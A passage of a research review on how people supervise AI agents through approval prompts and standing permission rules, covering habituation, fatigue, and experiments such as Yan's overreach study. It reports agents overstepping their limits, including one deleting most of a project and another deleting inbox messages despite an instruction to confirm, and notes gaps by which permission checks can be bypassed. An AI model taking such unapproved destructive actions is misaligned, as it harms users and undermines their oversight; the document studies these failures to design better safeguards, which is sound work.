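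Reviewers became more approving with experience. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing each reviewer's early and late periods shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%, largely because it averages over the gradual trend instead of comparing its two ends. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest did not change.

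Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserve more trust, they may have approved more under the pressure of a growing backlog, or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The team favours habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate held steady wrote about as many as before. The team argues that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

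The drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers read less carefully. Someone who approves a change usually has less to say about it than someone who sends it back, so comments could fall as approvals rise even if everybody read just as carefully. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to check its work less, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reduction in effort may be rational.

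The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog. But longer waits were not reliably associated with approval. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. If the backlog had pushed reviewers towards approval, it should have helped both people and agents. This comparison tracks a population month by month rather than the same individuals, so it weakens the workload explanation but doesn't rule it out.

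The possibility that the code got better is harder to dismiss, because the agents received updates during the year. Yu and colleagues point out that the typical pull request did not get smaller, and that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. However, size is a poor measure of quality, and each reviewer's experience grows as the date advances. A median of 17 reviews per person is not much data for separating the two. The team had no direct measure of the code's quality, and acknowledges that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Reviewers evidently approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but nobody knows whether their approvals became worse.

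The explanations may also be true at the same time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, likewise warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit or fatigue, or to keep the work moving.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a fault in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The study did not follow participants over months.

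Programming skill helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that long use of agents teaches people when to trust them, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. Participants also did better in the second half, fixing 18 of 35 faults compared with 10 of 36 in the first. Between the halves they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out, feedback that people who click through prompts rarely get. The improvement might come from that feedback or from practice.

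### Prompts that people can't read

Attention helps only if the prompt gives the user enough information to judge the action. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts show a raw command on a single line, and even an attentive user may not be able to tell from it what will happen.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. About seven in ten came from GitHub issues. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and deleted home folders, and the others demonstrate an attack or point out a flaw. The team judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the agent asked but the prompt did not make clear what the command would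 do. A few reports belong to both groups.

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could also choose not to be asked about that editing command again. A short command can be just as hard to judge. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` is agreeing to whatever the script contains.

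Players of the browser game missed only 12% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but they missed 35% of those that went outside the task, such as one that opens a file of passwords. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 65% of the time. Its name suggests a routine check, but it ran a script that sent data to an outside address. To spot the danger, players had to look beyond the command to the agent's log just above the prompt, where the script was visible.

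Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. The reports suggest how this happens. Some products run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. When a legitimate command fails there, the product offers to run it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turn the sandbox off. In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

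Turning prompts off can be reasonable for a user who can't tell harmful ones from harmless ones. She gains almost nothing by reading them, and turning them off may spare her hundreds of interruptions. But she also loses the chance to refuse plainly destructive commands, the kind people recognize best.

The reports can't show how common any of this is. People write them when something has gone wrong, so they leave out users who turned off their prompts without incident and occasions when a prompt prevented harm. The 80 cases therefore can't be used to estimate the risk of working without prompts. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, after the researchers had worked through 100 reports by hand, and the researchers then reviewed its labels. The team proposes its own solution, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them, and the finding favours that design.

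Some people who turn prompts off still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the agent's overall progress instead of judging each action, although the figures don't measure whether they interrupt at the right moments.

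## Why judgement falls off

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Tiredness is one possible explanation, but people use the word "fatigue" for at least five different causes of poor decisions. A rest does little, for example, for someone who clicks "allow" because the last fifty prompts were harmless. The table lists the causes and the pattern each would produce.

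| Cause | What happens | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A person responds less to a prompt after seeing many like it without consequence | Errors rise with the number of similar prompts, and fall after a spell without them or when a prompt looks new |
| Interruption | The prompt arrives while the person is busy with something else | Errors are common from the first prompt, and rarer when it arrives at a pause |
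| Time pressure | A deadline leaves too little time to examine the action | Errors rise as the deadline gets shorter |
| Stress | A threat or challenge sets off a bodily response that changes how the person thinks | Errors follow the stressful event, even after very few prompts |
| Depletion, or decision fatigue | Earlier decisions leave the person less willing to make an effort | Errors rise with the amount of deciding of any kind, and fall after a rest |

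Several of these causes could explain a decline over a session, because someone who has answered many prompts has also made many decisions and has probably become absorbed in the work. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to vary one while holding the others steady.

### Habituation

Habituation has the best evidence of the five, partly because researchers have followed it in the same people over days and weeks. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw a set of computer security warnings four times, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. With each repetition, activity fell in parts of the brain that process images. Participants also rested their gaze on fewer points per image, about 9.1 on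 the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The team added new software pictures every day to separate the effect of repetition from fatigue in the scanner. Attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but on the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

People can look at a warning less and still decide correctly, so the team also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. More than a third of the 7,248 warnings included a permission the researchers had told the students never to accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The 102 students had passed a quiz on these permissions, so they knew what to refuse. They saw about five warnings a day. At the start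 they refused 87% of the risky apps, and by the end they refused 64%.

The researchers randomly assigned the students to warnings that always looked the same or warnings that kept changing in appearance. Refusals fell to 55% in the first group but only to 76% in the second. Some of the decline in both groups might have come from students reasonably inferring that the apps were harmless, which they were, rather than from a lapse of attention. But both groups could learn this equally well, so learning can't explain the gap of 21 percentage points.

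The team's statistical model shows how gradual the change was. For warnings that always looked the same, the probability *p* that a student refused a risky app after seeing *n* warnings follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*

This gives a refusal rate of about 89% at the start and 54% after 71 warnings, which is roughly how many a student saw in three weeks. Each warning lowered the odds of refusal by less than 3%, so the students may well not have noticed the change. After a day or more without warnings, the odds of refusal were about twice as high, although this estimate is imprecise. An agent's user might see 71 prompts in a single morning, with no such break.

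Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested more directly whether people were habituated or just tired. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to click away a box showing their score. Once, a fake security warning appeared in place of the score box. Half of the participants saw the warning after their first picture, before any score box, and the other half after their fifteenth.

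One of the warnings, a website's request for the user's location, closely resembled the score box. The fitted odds imply that about 25% of people accepted it after the first picture and 46% after the fifteenth. Acceptance also rose for a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, though the evidence for this was weaker. It did not detectably rise for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet that could run code. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster after fifteen pictures than after one. If they had been tired, or had got used to clicking away whatever appeared, they should have treated the duck like the score box.

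The task took only about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about tiredness after a day's work. Vance and colleagues also accept that people may have become engrossed in the sorting, though that would probably have affected responses to the duck as well. A later paper with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study on how habituation spreads from ordinary notifications to security warnings. It argues that this can happen even when a person can consciously tell the two apart.

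Harmless approval prompts therefore reduce people's attention to other kinds of prompts too. If Marta's agent uses the same box for calendar entries and payments, approving thirty calendar entries can make her less attentive to her first payment. She may also already be habituated when she starts, after years of dismissing similar boxes in other software. That could partly explain why Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

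People don't ignore all warnings, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from consenting Firefox and Chrome users to measure responses to 25.4 million security warnings. Firefox users went ahead after only 7% of warnings about malicious software, while Chrome users went ahead after 70% of warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, but the identity warnings often had an innocent cause, such as a badly configured server.

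Within Chrome's identity warnings, people dismissed the most common error most often and fastest:

| Error | Share of identity warnings | Users who went ahead | Time within which they had dismissed about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer of the site's certificate | 56% | 82% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate for a different site name | 25% | 63% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 18% | 57% | 2.7 seconds |

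Habituation would produce this order, but the comparison is not an experiment. Akhawe and Felt note that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked on their last visit, whereas a site with an unknown issuer shows the error every time. People might therefore have a better reason to hesitate over an expired certificate, which is the rarer error.

The overall rates also depend on how each browser handled repeat visits. Chrome showed the warning every time, while Firefox by default remembered the user's decision. Suppose someone turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. In Chrome they go ahead after nine of ten warnings (90%), and in Firefox after one of two (50%), even though they behave identically. Approval rates for agents have the same problem when one product remembers answers and another doesn't.

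### Interruption and time pressure

People usually hand a task to an agent so they can do something else, and most approval prompts therefore interrupt them. A person in the middle of writing an email may click whatever closes the prompt. If so, errors should be common from the first prompt and should depend on what the person was doing, regardless of how many prompts came before.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The figure does not separate these two reasons. In the Batman experiment, about a quarter of people accepted the location request after a single picture, too early for the score box to have habituated them. They were in the middle of a task with money at stake, but some of them might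 have accepted the request at any time. Experiments discussed later test the effect of interruption more directly by moving a prompt to a pause in the work.

People can be under time pressure without being interrupted. Marta might be giving the agent her full attention and still have only two minutes before a fare expires. Research on risky choices does not consistently show that deadlines make people careless.

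In Lin and Jia's *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (2023), 38 students chose repeatedly between a small bet and a riskier one five times as large. They had one, two or three seconds to choose, depending on the round, and picked the larger bet more often when they had less time. However, both bets were equally likely to win or lose, so each was worth nothing on average and neither choice was a mistake.

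Earlier studies that Lin and Jia review found mixed effects of time pressure on risk-taking. In one gambling experiment people became more cautious under a tight deadline, and in others they took more risks. In a further study, they became more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high. Time pressure can also narrow people's attention so that they use fewer of the available clues, although under a moderate deadline they sometimes keep the same method and work faster.

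It therefore seems likely that a very short deadline changes what people choose, but this evidence doesn't show whether they would approve too much or too little. A one-second limit is also far tighter than most deadlines an agent's user will face. The players in Wauters's browser game were under time pressure, but there was no untimed version to show how many of their mistakes it caused. Most approval prompts stay open until the user answers, so much of the pressure may come from the user's own wish to move on.

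### Stress

Acute stress is a person's immediate response to a threat or challenge. Researchers produce it by, for example, having people put a hand in very cold water or give a speech to a critical audience. Many studies then measure delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. They typically use the formula from Elster's example of the two rewards, but multiply the delay by a number *k* that stands for the person's impatience. If stress raised *k*, a stressed user might accept 20 euros now instead of 40 in a month.

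*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments that compared stressed people with controls. On average, the stressed people were 0.18 standard deviations more patient, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 more patient to 0.20 less patient. The experiments provide no evidence that stress makes people impatient, though it could still make them slightly less patient or moderately more patient. The result did not depend on the type of stress, the participants' sex or whether the money was real.

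A 2014 meta-analysis found that more stress was associated with more impatience, with a moderate to large effect. But some of its studies used questionnaires to measure how stressful people's lives were. People with difficult lives may have good reasons to want money sooner, so these studies can't isolate the effect of a stressful moment.

An approval also depends less on patience than on the user noticing that something is wrong and stopping herself from giving the usual answer. Psychologists call this self-restraint cognitive control. Forbes and colleagues cite a separate meta-analysis in which acute stress impaired it, but also a study in which stressed people could exercise it when told to. According to one theory, stress makes people fall back on habit, which for a regular user of agents would presumably mean clicking "allow". A recent replication failed to find this shift towards habit.

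The findings on risk conflict too. In one study, stress made men take more risks and women fewer. Timing may explain some of the conflict. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025) points out that most experiments have tested people when the stress hormone cortisol was at its peak, 20 to 40 minutes after the stress began. The nervous system reacts much sooner. If a prompt says that the agent is about to delete a folder, the user will probably answer within seconds, so studies of the cortisol peak may not apply.

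### Depletion from many decisions

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence comes from a study of parole hearings, in which judges were much more likely to release prisoners whose cases they heard in the morning or just after a food break. The researchers assumed that the order of cases was close to random, and concluded that tired judges had fallen back on the easier and safer choice of keeping people in prison.

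*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the dispute that followed. Critics argued mainly that the study had overestimated the effect, and an unpublished replication found a weaker one. Later studies of courts have had mixed results. A more general problem is that someone usually sets the schedule in advance. If easy cases tend to come first, decisions will change during the day even if nobody gets tired.

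Other evidence seems to support the idea. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) covers 23 studies, more than half of them from healthcare. In one study of about 606,000 earnings forecasts, financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. In another, nurses made more conservative decisions the longer they had gone without a break. The largest court study, with 39,157 cases, found only small and inconsistent effects. The review also mentions car buyers who were more likely to accept default options after a series of complicated choices, perhaps the closest case to an approval prompt. However, its aim was to describe the causes and effects of decision fatigue, so it can't settle whether the effect is real. It also reports that several preregistered experiments failed to reproduce ego depletion,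 the older theory that self-control draws on a limited mental resource.

Andersson and colleagues object that decision fatigue theory rarely predicts in advance which way decisions should shift. A tired judge is supposed to refuse parole, and a tired triage nurse to send the patient to hospital. Decision fatigue could likewise explain a rise in approvals of an agent's actions, because "allow" is the easy click, or a rise in refusals, because "deny" is the safe one, so either result would give the theory little support.

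To avoid this, the team published its predictions and methods before it had access to the data. The data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses at a Swedish telephone service, where specialist nurses judge how urgently callers need medical care. The team predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and would rate calls as more urgent.

The test used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. By then, nurses from the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while nurses who had just started had worked about half an hour and taken four. Calls went to either group more or less at random, so any difference in ratings should have come from the nurses and not the patients. The team also compared busy runs of calls just before a break with those just after it.

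It found no evidence for either prediction. In every comparison, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio probably overstates the case against an effect, because the researchers' prior assumptions gave considerable weight to changes of ten points on an urgency scale that only runs from 0 to 4. The estimates are more informative. Nurses at the end of a shift rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. The team had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.20, so if fatigue did affect the ratings, the effect was small. The differences around breaks were also small and went in the opposite direction.

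In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 21.1% at about midnight. The difference probably arises because people who call at midnight have more serious problems, but it could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Someone who finds that users approve more of an agent's actions in the evening should likewise check whether the agent is asking about different things then.

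The Swedish result may not carry over fully to approval prompts. The nurses were specialists with software to guide them, and they took about 21 calls in a typical shift. A user can answer that many prompts in a few minutes. The study also inferred tiredness from hours worked instead of asking the nurses how they felt. Still, the work was demanding and repetitive. If several hours of it barely changed the nurses' judgements, decision fatigue is unlikely to explain why a person stops reading prompts within an hour.

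### Which remedy for which cause

Doctors who prescribe drugs through hospital software are probably the closest comparison to an agent's user. The software interrupts them with an alert when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes, and doctors override most of these alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor may know that the patient has tolerated both drugs for years. An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

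Doctors' waning attention to these alerts is usually called alert fatigue. Choudhury and Saravanan treat it as a separate subject from decision fatigue and left out studies that dealt only with alert fatigue. A doctor who returns from a break will find just as many irrelevant alerts as before, so removing alerts that rarely change what doctors do is a more promising response for a hospital than giving them rest. The remaining alerts would more often be worth reading.

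Approval prompts for agents call for the same response, because habituation is the only one of the five causes with strong evidence from both the laboratory and the field. The main remedy is to show fewer prompts about harmless actions. It also helps to make prompts about serious actions look different from the rest. Time away from prompts restores some attention, but the studies measured recovery after a day or more, so a short break may achieve much less.

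*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) describes a dilemma for browsers that remember a user's decision to ignore a warning. If the browser keeps asking about a false alarm, people stop believing its warnings, but if it never asks again, a single mistake becomes permanent. In a field experiment over several months, results differed substantially across six policies for how long to remember the decision. The same dilemma applies to an agent that remembers an "allow".

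To avoid interrupting the user, the agent could hold its questions until she finishes what she is doing, provided that nothing expires in the meantime. The evidence for this is weaker than for habituation, but waiting often does little harm. If there is a real deadline, the agent should ask early enough for the user to think, or reserve something refundable while she decides. Researchers disagree about how time pressure changes people's choices, but a user can't check facts that she has no time to read.

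The evidence doesn't justify relying on rest breaks, the natural remedy for depletion. Andersson and colleagues conclude that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy without evidence from the particular workplace. The findings on stress are too mixed to support any specific design, but letting upset users postpone actions they can't undo is a reasonable precaution.

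A company that wants to know which cause affects its own users could ask them. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 people as real warnings came up, asking why they heeded or ignored them. But people often report their own security behaviour inaccurately, and someone who has become habituated may not know it. The company could check the answers with a comparison like the Swedish one, looking at users who answer the same kind of prompt at the same time of day, some after few earlier prompts and others after many.

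The choice of remedy would have mattered for Marta, who approved a public reply after thirty harmless calendar entries and emails. If she had taken a break after the thirtieth, the next prompt would still have looked just like the others. If the agent had saved all its questions for the end of her meeting, she might have read the first few carefully and still skimmed the last. But if the agent had not asked about the thirty harmless actions, the public reply would have been the first prompt she saw that day. That would have required her to decide beforehand which actions the agent could take without asking.

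## Deciding in advance with standing rules

Marta could have avoided the thirty harmless prompts by setting three standing rules: allow calendar entries and replies to invitations, ask before payments, and never post in public. But a rule works only if the software can identify which actions it covers. The "yes" on the event page is both a reply, which her rules would allow, and a public post, which they would forbid. Whether the agent sends it would depend on how the software labels the action and what it does when two rules conflict.

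### From a rule to a blocked call

An agent can fail to follow an instruction. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then saw it delete messages from her inbox. With a standing rule, a separate program checks each tool call before it runs, so the agent can't get past the rule by forgetting or misreading it.

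The user first has to express the rule in a form this program can check. In Claude Code, users write patterns for tools and their inputs. For example, `Bash(python:*)` covers every shell command that starts with `python`. In Yan's design, people instead choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In *AC4A* (2026), a model turns a sentence, such as one about seeing the July calendar, into a formal permission, which the user can correct before adding it.

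Yan also built a prototype that connects rules about consequences to real tools. It works in four steps:

1. The agent connects to a service, and the prototype, which sits between them, receives the list of tools on offer.
2. A model reads each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as "spend" or "delete". The prototype stores these labels.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the prototype looks up the labels and finds the user's rules for them.
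4. It then forwards the call, blocks it or shows the user a prompt.

The model labels tools rather than individual calls, so it can miss differences that matter to the user. A browser's click tool has the same labels whether Marta's agent is opening a menu or publishing her reply.

The labels are also sometimes wrong. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model's labels matched those of human reviewers for the main action on 90% and for the full set of actions on 69%. These tools were harder to label than average because Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. In the remaining misses, the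 model had mislabeled the tool with confidence.

Even when a tool is labelled correctly, the agent may have another way to do the same thing. The University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, explains that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands. A control on one doesn't automatically cover the other, so someone who forbids the agent to read a folder has to check both.

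### When rules conflict or none applies

Suppose Marta tells her agent to ask before payments but allows payments to her usual hotel chain. She probably means the second rule as an exception to the first. In Claude Code the exception has no effect, because the program checks ask rules before allow rules, and Anthropic's documentation explains that a more specific rule gets no priority. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the company's own agent software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so the hotel payment would go through without a prompt. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* says that the coding agent CodeBuddy Code also applies allow rules from trusted sources before ask rules.

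The table compares four systems, including Conleash, a research prototype designed by Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026) to let users reuse an approval within limits.

| System | Broad "ask", narrower "allow" | Broad "never", narrower "allow" | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Blocks | The session's permission mode decides, or the application does |
| Yan's prototype | Asks | Blocks | Asks |
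| Docker | Runs the action | Blocks | The session's safety mode decides |
| Conleash | Has no "ask" rules | Runs the action, unless the user made the "never" absolute | Asks |

Letting the strictest rule win protects a user who forgot about an old, generous permission, but it prevents her from making an exception to a general ban. Letting the more specific rule win allows exceptions, but a careless one can permit actions the ban was meant to stop. Conleash handles this by separating ordinary refusals from absolute ones, which no later permission can override. If two equally specific rules conflict, it asks the user.

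Users can also find it hard to see which rules are in force. Claude Code reads rules from several settings files, and *Stop asking me*, a blog post from March 2026, points out that it merges their lists of permissions. A narrow allow rule for one project therefore doesn't cancel a broad one in the user's personal settings. *AC4A* describes a similar problem, where removing one of two overlapping permissions may not end the access because the other still covers it.

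### Yan's experiment

Standing rules could protect people better than approval prompts, since people can write them without an agent waiting for an answer. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents, after exclusions, who did not work in software. Each session took about 11 minutes.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox in the morning to planning a trip in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

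- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- buying travel insurance for 12 dollars
- buying a lounge pass for 25 dollars
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was going travelling

All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of these actions but decided on them in different ways. The first group answered a prompt for every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and participants answered prompts for the other ten. The third group began by setting one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

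| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order, Yan found that rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than prompts (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules rarely interfered with the task, as "never" rules blocked only 11 of the 385 required actions that this group supervised.

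The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people made every refusal in the middle column, and the column doesn't measure how well a model blocks overreach. The second group differed from the first mainly in seeing eight fewer harmless prompts, and it refused no more of the overreach. This is some evidence against the idea that removing harmless prompts makes people judge the rest better, although 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to matter much.

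The rules did save some effort, though the overall saving compared with prompts alone was too uncertain to rely on. The figures imply that participants spent about 31 seconds writing their four rules and 98 seconds answering the prompts that followed. Because the rules need writing only once, on a second day like the first they would save roughly 44 of the 142 seconds spent with prompts alone.

### Why the rules blocked so little

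Participants mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" in all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions led to a prompt. Participants approved 133 of these and refused 66. "Never" rules blocked another 31 actions, and "allow" rules let 15 run.

The settled rules therefore did fairly well, blocking about two thirds of the overreach they covered. Most of the trouble came from the prompts, which this group refused less often than the first group did. If they had refused prompts at the same rate, they would have stopped about 150 of the 245 actions, or 61%, which is as good as prompting for everything.

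The experiment did not collect participants' reasons, so it isn't clear why the group with rules approved so much more. Part of the difference comes from which prompts its members saw. Someone who forbade access to private information never saw the prompts about bank transactions and messages, so those prompts went only to more permissive people. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused every overreach prompt their rules kept from them, they would have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set rules, or took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working.

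Yan's method of assigning participants raises another doubt. The study first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later put all newcomers in the group with rules because it was too small. Yan repeated the analysis without these latecomers and found a slightly larger difference, with rules blocking 25 points less than prompts, which suggests that the latecomers did not produce the result. However, that analysis included only 16 people with rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Equal odds of assignment would very rarely produce such a small group. Either the odds were unequal or more people dropped out when they had to write rules, in which case those who stayed might not be typical.

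The preference for "ask" is easier to understand, because three of the four categories contained both required actions and overreach. A "never" rule could have blocked the airport ride, and an "allow" rule could have let the agent pay for the lounge. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category. When their two answers differed, they chose "ask" for the category in 53 of 66 cases. Even when they had answered "never" twice or "allow" twice, they chose the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

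Coarse categories are only part of the explanation. All the actions in the private-information category were overreach, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for it. If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. But participants couldn't have known that all the actions would be overreach when they set the rule, and someone who expects to make occasional exceptions has good reason to choose "ask".

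Participants who chose "ask" gave up some of the protection that an earlier decision could have provided. In 56 cases, participants had said "never" to an example of an overreach action and were later prompted about that action because their rule was "ask". They approved the action in 24 of these cases. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details. But if their earlier answer was closer to what they would want on reflection, the "ask" rule let them abandon it.

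The experiment can't show which approvals were mistakes, because Yan counted everything outside the assigned task as overreach. Participants also had nothing to lose, since the assistant spent no real money and read no real messages. People facing real consequences might set stricter rules or refuse more requests at the prompt. The experiment also compared complete designs, which differed in the timing and number of decisions as well as in who made the rules. It therefore shows that letting people write rules doesn't guarantee better protection, but not how well more specific rules would work.

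Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the difference. Yan suggests that before users choose "ask", software should show them examples of the actions that will trigger prompts and an estimate of how many prompts there will be.

### Rules that allow almost everything

Programmers who use Claude Code seem to have the opposite problem. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule, and many of them had made it nearly unlimited. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter (a program that runs code, such as Python). Anthropic treats the two as essentially equivalent because a script can contain any command.

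The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an almost unlimited one. If they cover only users who had written a rule, about half of those users did, or roughly a quarter of all active users. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

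The figures don't show how much harm these rules caused or why people wrote them. Someone who runs Python scripts all day may accept the risk to avoid constant interruptions. But `Bash(python:*)` is a poor way to express that choice because it allows any command that starts with `python`, regardless of scope, risk, task or environment. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* based their permission decisions on those factors.

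People can also create a broad rule without meaning to. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a Claude Code user approves a shell command and clicks "don't ask again", the approval is permanent for that command in that project, while the same choice for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Someone who clicks it for a shell command to get past an annoying prompt may still be relying on that decision months later, when the reasons for it no longer hold.

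Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because commands matching those rules would skip the mode's automated check. The rules stay in the settings files, however, and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to supervise the agent more closely may therefore find that many of the commands she wanted to check run without an approval prompt.

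### Reusing an approval within limits

One remedy is to build narrow rules from decisions the user has already made. Yan gives the example of someone who keeps approving messages to the same person. The software could suggest a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, because her past approvals may have been careless. Participants in the experiment approved two thirds of the actions they saw that overstepped their own rules, so software that learned from their approvals without confirmation would have learned to overreach.

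Michael and Roesner found two proposals that automatically update the rules based on what a user allows or denies, without letting her prevent or reverse the update. When Conleash needs an approval, it instead lets the user choose how broadly her answer applies by offering several versions of the permission, from the one file to the whole folder.

To find out whether an earlier approval covers a new action, Conleash describes each tool call in four parts: the source of the information (*s*), its destination (*d*), its sensitivity (*t*) and the set of things the call does (*E*), such as reading, writing or deleting. An approval for (*s*′, *d*′, *t*′, *E*′) covers a new call only if

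*s* ≤ *s*′, *d* ≤ *d*′, *t* ≤ *t*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

Here "≤" means "no broader than", and the last condition means that the call takes only actions the approval included. Suppose a user lets the agent read ordinary files in a sales folder. The agent can then read another file there without asking. Conleash asks again if the agent tries to search her home folder, because the source is too broad, or to delete a file, because the action is new.

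Conleash also tracks sensitive information as it moves between tools. Suppose a user forbids sending private files to outsiders. If the agent compresses such a file and tries to email the archive to an outsider, Conleash blocks the email, even if the user otherwise lets the agent send email.

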